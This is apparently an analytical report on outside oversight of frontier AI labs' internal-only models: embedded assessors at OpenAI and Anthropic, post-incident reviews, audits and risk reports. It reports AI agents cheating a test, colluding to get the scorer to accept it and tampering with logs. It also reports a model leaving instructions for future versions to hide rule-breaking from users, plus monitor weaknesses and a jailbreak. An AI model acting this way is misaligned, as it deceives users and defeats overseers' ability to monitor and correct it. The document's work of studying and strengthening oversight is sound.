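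An AI company executive in 2026 is easier to resist than a secret committee that controls the country's only frontier project, because each developer still has competitors and the government can investigate it from outside. A joint committee could weaken both checks if it brought the companies together and made officials responsible for decisions they would otherwise question. One executive with no effective board is probably more dangerous than a committee that reviews one company's models, but the secret committee could be far more dangerous than either.

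A government that sets up a joint committee should give it the power to freeze a model's use or training, but not to direct the model. A committee that only decides whether OpenAI's staff may use a new model can't put the model's agents to work for itself, and its worst mistakes are needless delays and bad approvals. If it could also rewrite the model's goals or assign it work, its members would face the same temptation to misuse the model as the executive they were supposed to restrain.

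## Outside checks on the companies' decisions

The chief executive, board or joint committee that decides what happens to an internal-only model gets most of the evidence from the company's own staff. A released model is easier to check because outsiders can use it without asking permission. Amazon's researchers, for example, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards just by prompting it. Outsiders can't test an internal-only model this way, so an outside check needs either the company's consent or a law that compels it.

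Even with access, testing the finished model may not be enough. Apollo Research argued in September that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It wants third parties to assess whole training runs. According to Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, these assessors would study checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), the tasks and rewards, records of what the model did, and how the developer responded to warning signs, which nobody can learn by prompting a model. Apollo plans to do such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. However, the model mainly responsible for the break-in was one OpenAI never meant to release, which supports Apollo's argument.

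### OpenAI's four assessors

Dario Amodei proposed in his September essay that companies let assessors work inside them, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised such assessors "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI also presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord.

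| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Six people for four months, paid. Two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | Unpaid. METR sets its own priorities within the run |
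| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety case documents | Six weeks, unpaid. No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Paid. Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

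Apollo's work is the most directly relevant to internal use. One of the four claims it will test is that models haven't tried to subvert their safeguards while OpenAI's staff were using them. The others are that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and rule-breaking from users.

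Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these rules at length on thezvi.

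OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and can ask for confidential evidence to be cut from the reports. It agreed not to withhold data or request cuts just because the findings are unfavourable. That commitment protects Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence, because most details of how a model got around a safeguard are security-sensitive. OpenAI could therefore often have a legitimate reason to remove the evidence readers would most need to judge a finding.

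The Safety and Security Committee, the part of the OpenAI Foundation's board that can halt a release, will see full reports and can question the assessors directly, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). This may be the most useful term in the agreements, because the committee otherwise relies on OpenAI's staff for information.

### Employee-like access

The main complaint about the agreements is that they don't deliver what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* includes her comments and OpenAI's reply.

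Employees' Slack messages could matter a lot to outside assessors. One of OpenAI's teams saw an early warning of the Hugging Face break-in, but the company's leaders missed that warning. Employees may discuss such a warning among themselves without putting it in a formal report, and assessors who see only the approved documents would miss it.

METR also got a narrower task than it wanted. In October it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two agreeing on its scope. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the research teams. Mother Jones'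 publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the article discloses.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired consider the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge. All three had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in. One, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise". Another, Mikita Balesni, says he asked colleagues why assessors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had publicly promised so much more, and that nobody had a good answer. The three have an obvious grievance, but they also know better than most outsiders how the access worked in practice.

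OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

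This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it doesn't show that OpenAI kept the promise. An employee doesn't have to ask the company before talking to a colleague. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements are worth having and plausibly meet the Accord's requirements, but fall well short of what Altman pledged. He also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 comes closest, because it would look at how test results inform release decisions. Even then, no outsider would review the decision to start using a model internally.

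### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic has come much closer to meeting its own commitment, though so far with only one evaluator. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

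Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require METR to cut material in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly dispute the cuts without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This is almost the reverse of the rules on staff in Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI.

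The ban on architecture could matter. Astra's reasoning reportedly became harder to monitor because the model's design changed. If Anthropic made a similar change, METR might see monitoring get worse without being able to examine the cause.

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to cuts they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business, and was in talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic describes its partnerships with organizations other than METR as early, with more limited rights,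 so it has only partly fulfilled its commitment to outside evaluators in general.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom bank regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer, whereas banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. METR's staff will presumably have to choose a few questions. A bigger weakness of the comparison is that a bank can't legally decline an examination or choose its examiner. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement, which is voluntary.

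### Two reviews after the break-in

METR and Redwood Research carried out two short reviews at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In the first, two METR employees and a Redwood researcher investigated how the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had behaved. OpenAI originally gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The three reviewers therefore had at most 18 person-days on site to investigate an incident involving about 1,200 agents.

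The investigators still found out a lot. Redwood's summary of the investigation (2026) reports that within four hours the agents developed a method of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept it, and even tried to tamper with logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, 44 days after the end of the week it covered. OpenAI doesn't seem to have censored it heavily. According to the report's opening, which the blog beSpacific (2026) reprinted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the removals noted in the text.

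The larger restriction was that OpenAI let the investigators study only the week of the attack, although its agents had been breaking into systems for about two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Their report therefore couldn't explain how the behaviour had developed before that week or why OpenAI had failed to act on the earlier signs. OpenAI's own report covered the two months in less depth.

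The three investigators also had to give much of the reading to AI agents because there was too much material. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the resulting analysis "very credulous" because the models were often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. Another investigator wrote that the analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The models doing the analysis were similar to the ones under investigation, so they may well have had some of the same blind spots. With more time, people could have checked more of the records themselves.

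The second review tested OpenAI's system for monitoring agents and ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden a large number of agent actions from the monitors.

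OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the review ended. METR and Redwood had agreed not to disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was still expanding it. The review was probably very useful to OpenAI, which could then fix flaws it had missed. Outsiders learned that the monitoring had been weaker than OpenAI thought, but they had little basis for judging how strong it had become.

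Soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July, and before either review was published, METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder, METR wanted these investigations to establish what "motives" drove the models and how training and deployment produced them, and it wanted independent researchers to conduct or at least review the work. Such an investigation would also have had to cover the weeks before the attack.

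### What would arrive in time

Other checks need less access than an embedded team does. Some can inform the decision to start using a model internally, while others mostly show later whether that decision was good.

| Check | What could reach a decision-maker before internal use | What would come only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | Problems seen during training, if the assessors are already inside | How the model behaves in staff's daily work, and most published findings |
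| Investigation after an incident | Lessons from earlier models | The causes of this model's failures |
| Annual audit | Whether the company followed its rules with earlier models | Whether it followed them with this one |
| Published risk report | The company's analysis, if it has to finish this before use begins | Outside reviews, and risks that appear in real work |
| Disclosure of the gap between internal and released models | Early test scores, such as perplexity from pre-training | How much more the model can do in practice |
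| Protected reports by employees | A warning from someone who worked on the training or tests | Failures and misuse that staff notice once they have the model |

Of the outside checks, an annual audit is the least likely to happen while a model is still internal-only. If audits take place every *T* days and a model stays internal-only for *w* days, the chance that an audit falls in that period is *w*/*T*, as long as *w* is shorter than *T* and the timing is unrelated. Anthropic's staff had wide access to Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it, so an annual audit would have had about a 12% chance of falling in that period, and a quarterly report about a 46% chance. Audits are better suited to finding habits, such as a company repeatedly starting internal use before its tests are finished. The external auditors that companies promised under the White House Accord could look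 for this if their task includes internal use.

Published risk reports contain more about the models themselves, but they can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's February 2026 report covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that neither the report nor the review applies to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were using widely from 24 February. METR's review came out on 8 May, 73 days after that date. Anthropic began an earlier pilot report in 2025 and revised it several times with METR and an internal team. By the time it was published, it mostly described the risks of the previous summer.

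The reviews were still useful despite the delay. METR (2026) concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, and METR thought the survey was too small and too poorly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. METR had been more positive about the evidence in a separate report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which it found generally clear. METR, which had seen the unredacted text, published its review of that report (2026) 29 days after the version it assessed. A company could get such criticism before using a model internally if it gave reviewers the draft report while the model was still in testing.

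METR has also assessed internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the four companies gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier external evaluations. METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026. A joint exercise can show whether one company's safeguards are unusually weak, which a review of that company alone would probably miss.

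If companies disclosed the gap between their internal and released models, outsiders would learn that a stronger model exists and roughly how far ahead it is, without seeing the model. In November, that information came from anonymous employees who spoke to Axios. A company could instead publish the scores of its best internal model and its best released model on the same tests, for example every month. A large gap wouldn't show that the internal model was dangerous, but it would give officials and directors a reason to ask for the safety evidence. A company that chose the tests could easily understate the gap, so an outside body should choose them or at least run them.

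Employees are often the first to know that something is wrong, and they can report it without waiting for an audit. Their protection has to cover reports to outside assessors as well as to managers and officials. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason for firing the three OpenAI researchers was some form of improper information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. He expects the firings to discourage other employees from speaking to assessors, whether or not OpenAI was justified. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but a researcher with a vague worry about a new model may not be sure that the worry qualifies.

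### No power to stop a model

Under the published terms, no outside assessor can stop a company from training, using or releasing a model. METR can publish an unfavourable finding about Anthropic, but the company can still proceed. OpenAI's assessors can take their concerns to the Safety and Security Committee, whose explicit power covers releases, so it is less clear what effect a warning about internal use would have.

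Government testers are in a similar position. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final safeguards, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports. The institute had no way to delay the launch until it had tested them.

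Giving assessors a veto would also create problems. Companies choose their assessors, pay some of them and could replace one that used its veto too often. An assessor that shared responsibility for approving a model might also be reluctant to criticise it later. METR's independence from Anthropic is easier to defend because METR doesn't make the company's decisions.

A company could give assessors more influence without a veto by promising not to start using a new model internally until they had sent its board a short written opinion. Apollo's four months would be far too long, since a developer can produce a new model in that time. But Anthropic already waits 14 days before a new model can help build its successors, and METR's staff are already on site. If the wait covered all internal use outside safety testing, six people could spend the two weeks checking the company's results and running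 their own tests. They would probably miss failures that show up only in long, realistic work, so they would need to be able to revise their opinion once the company's staff were using the model.
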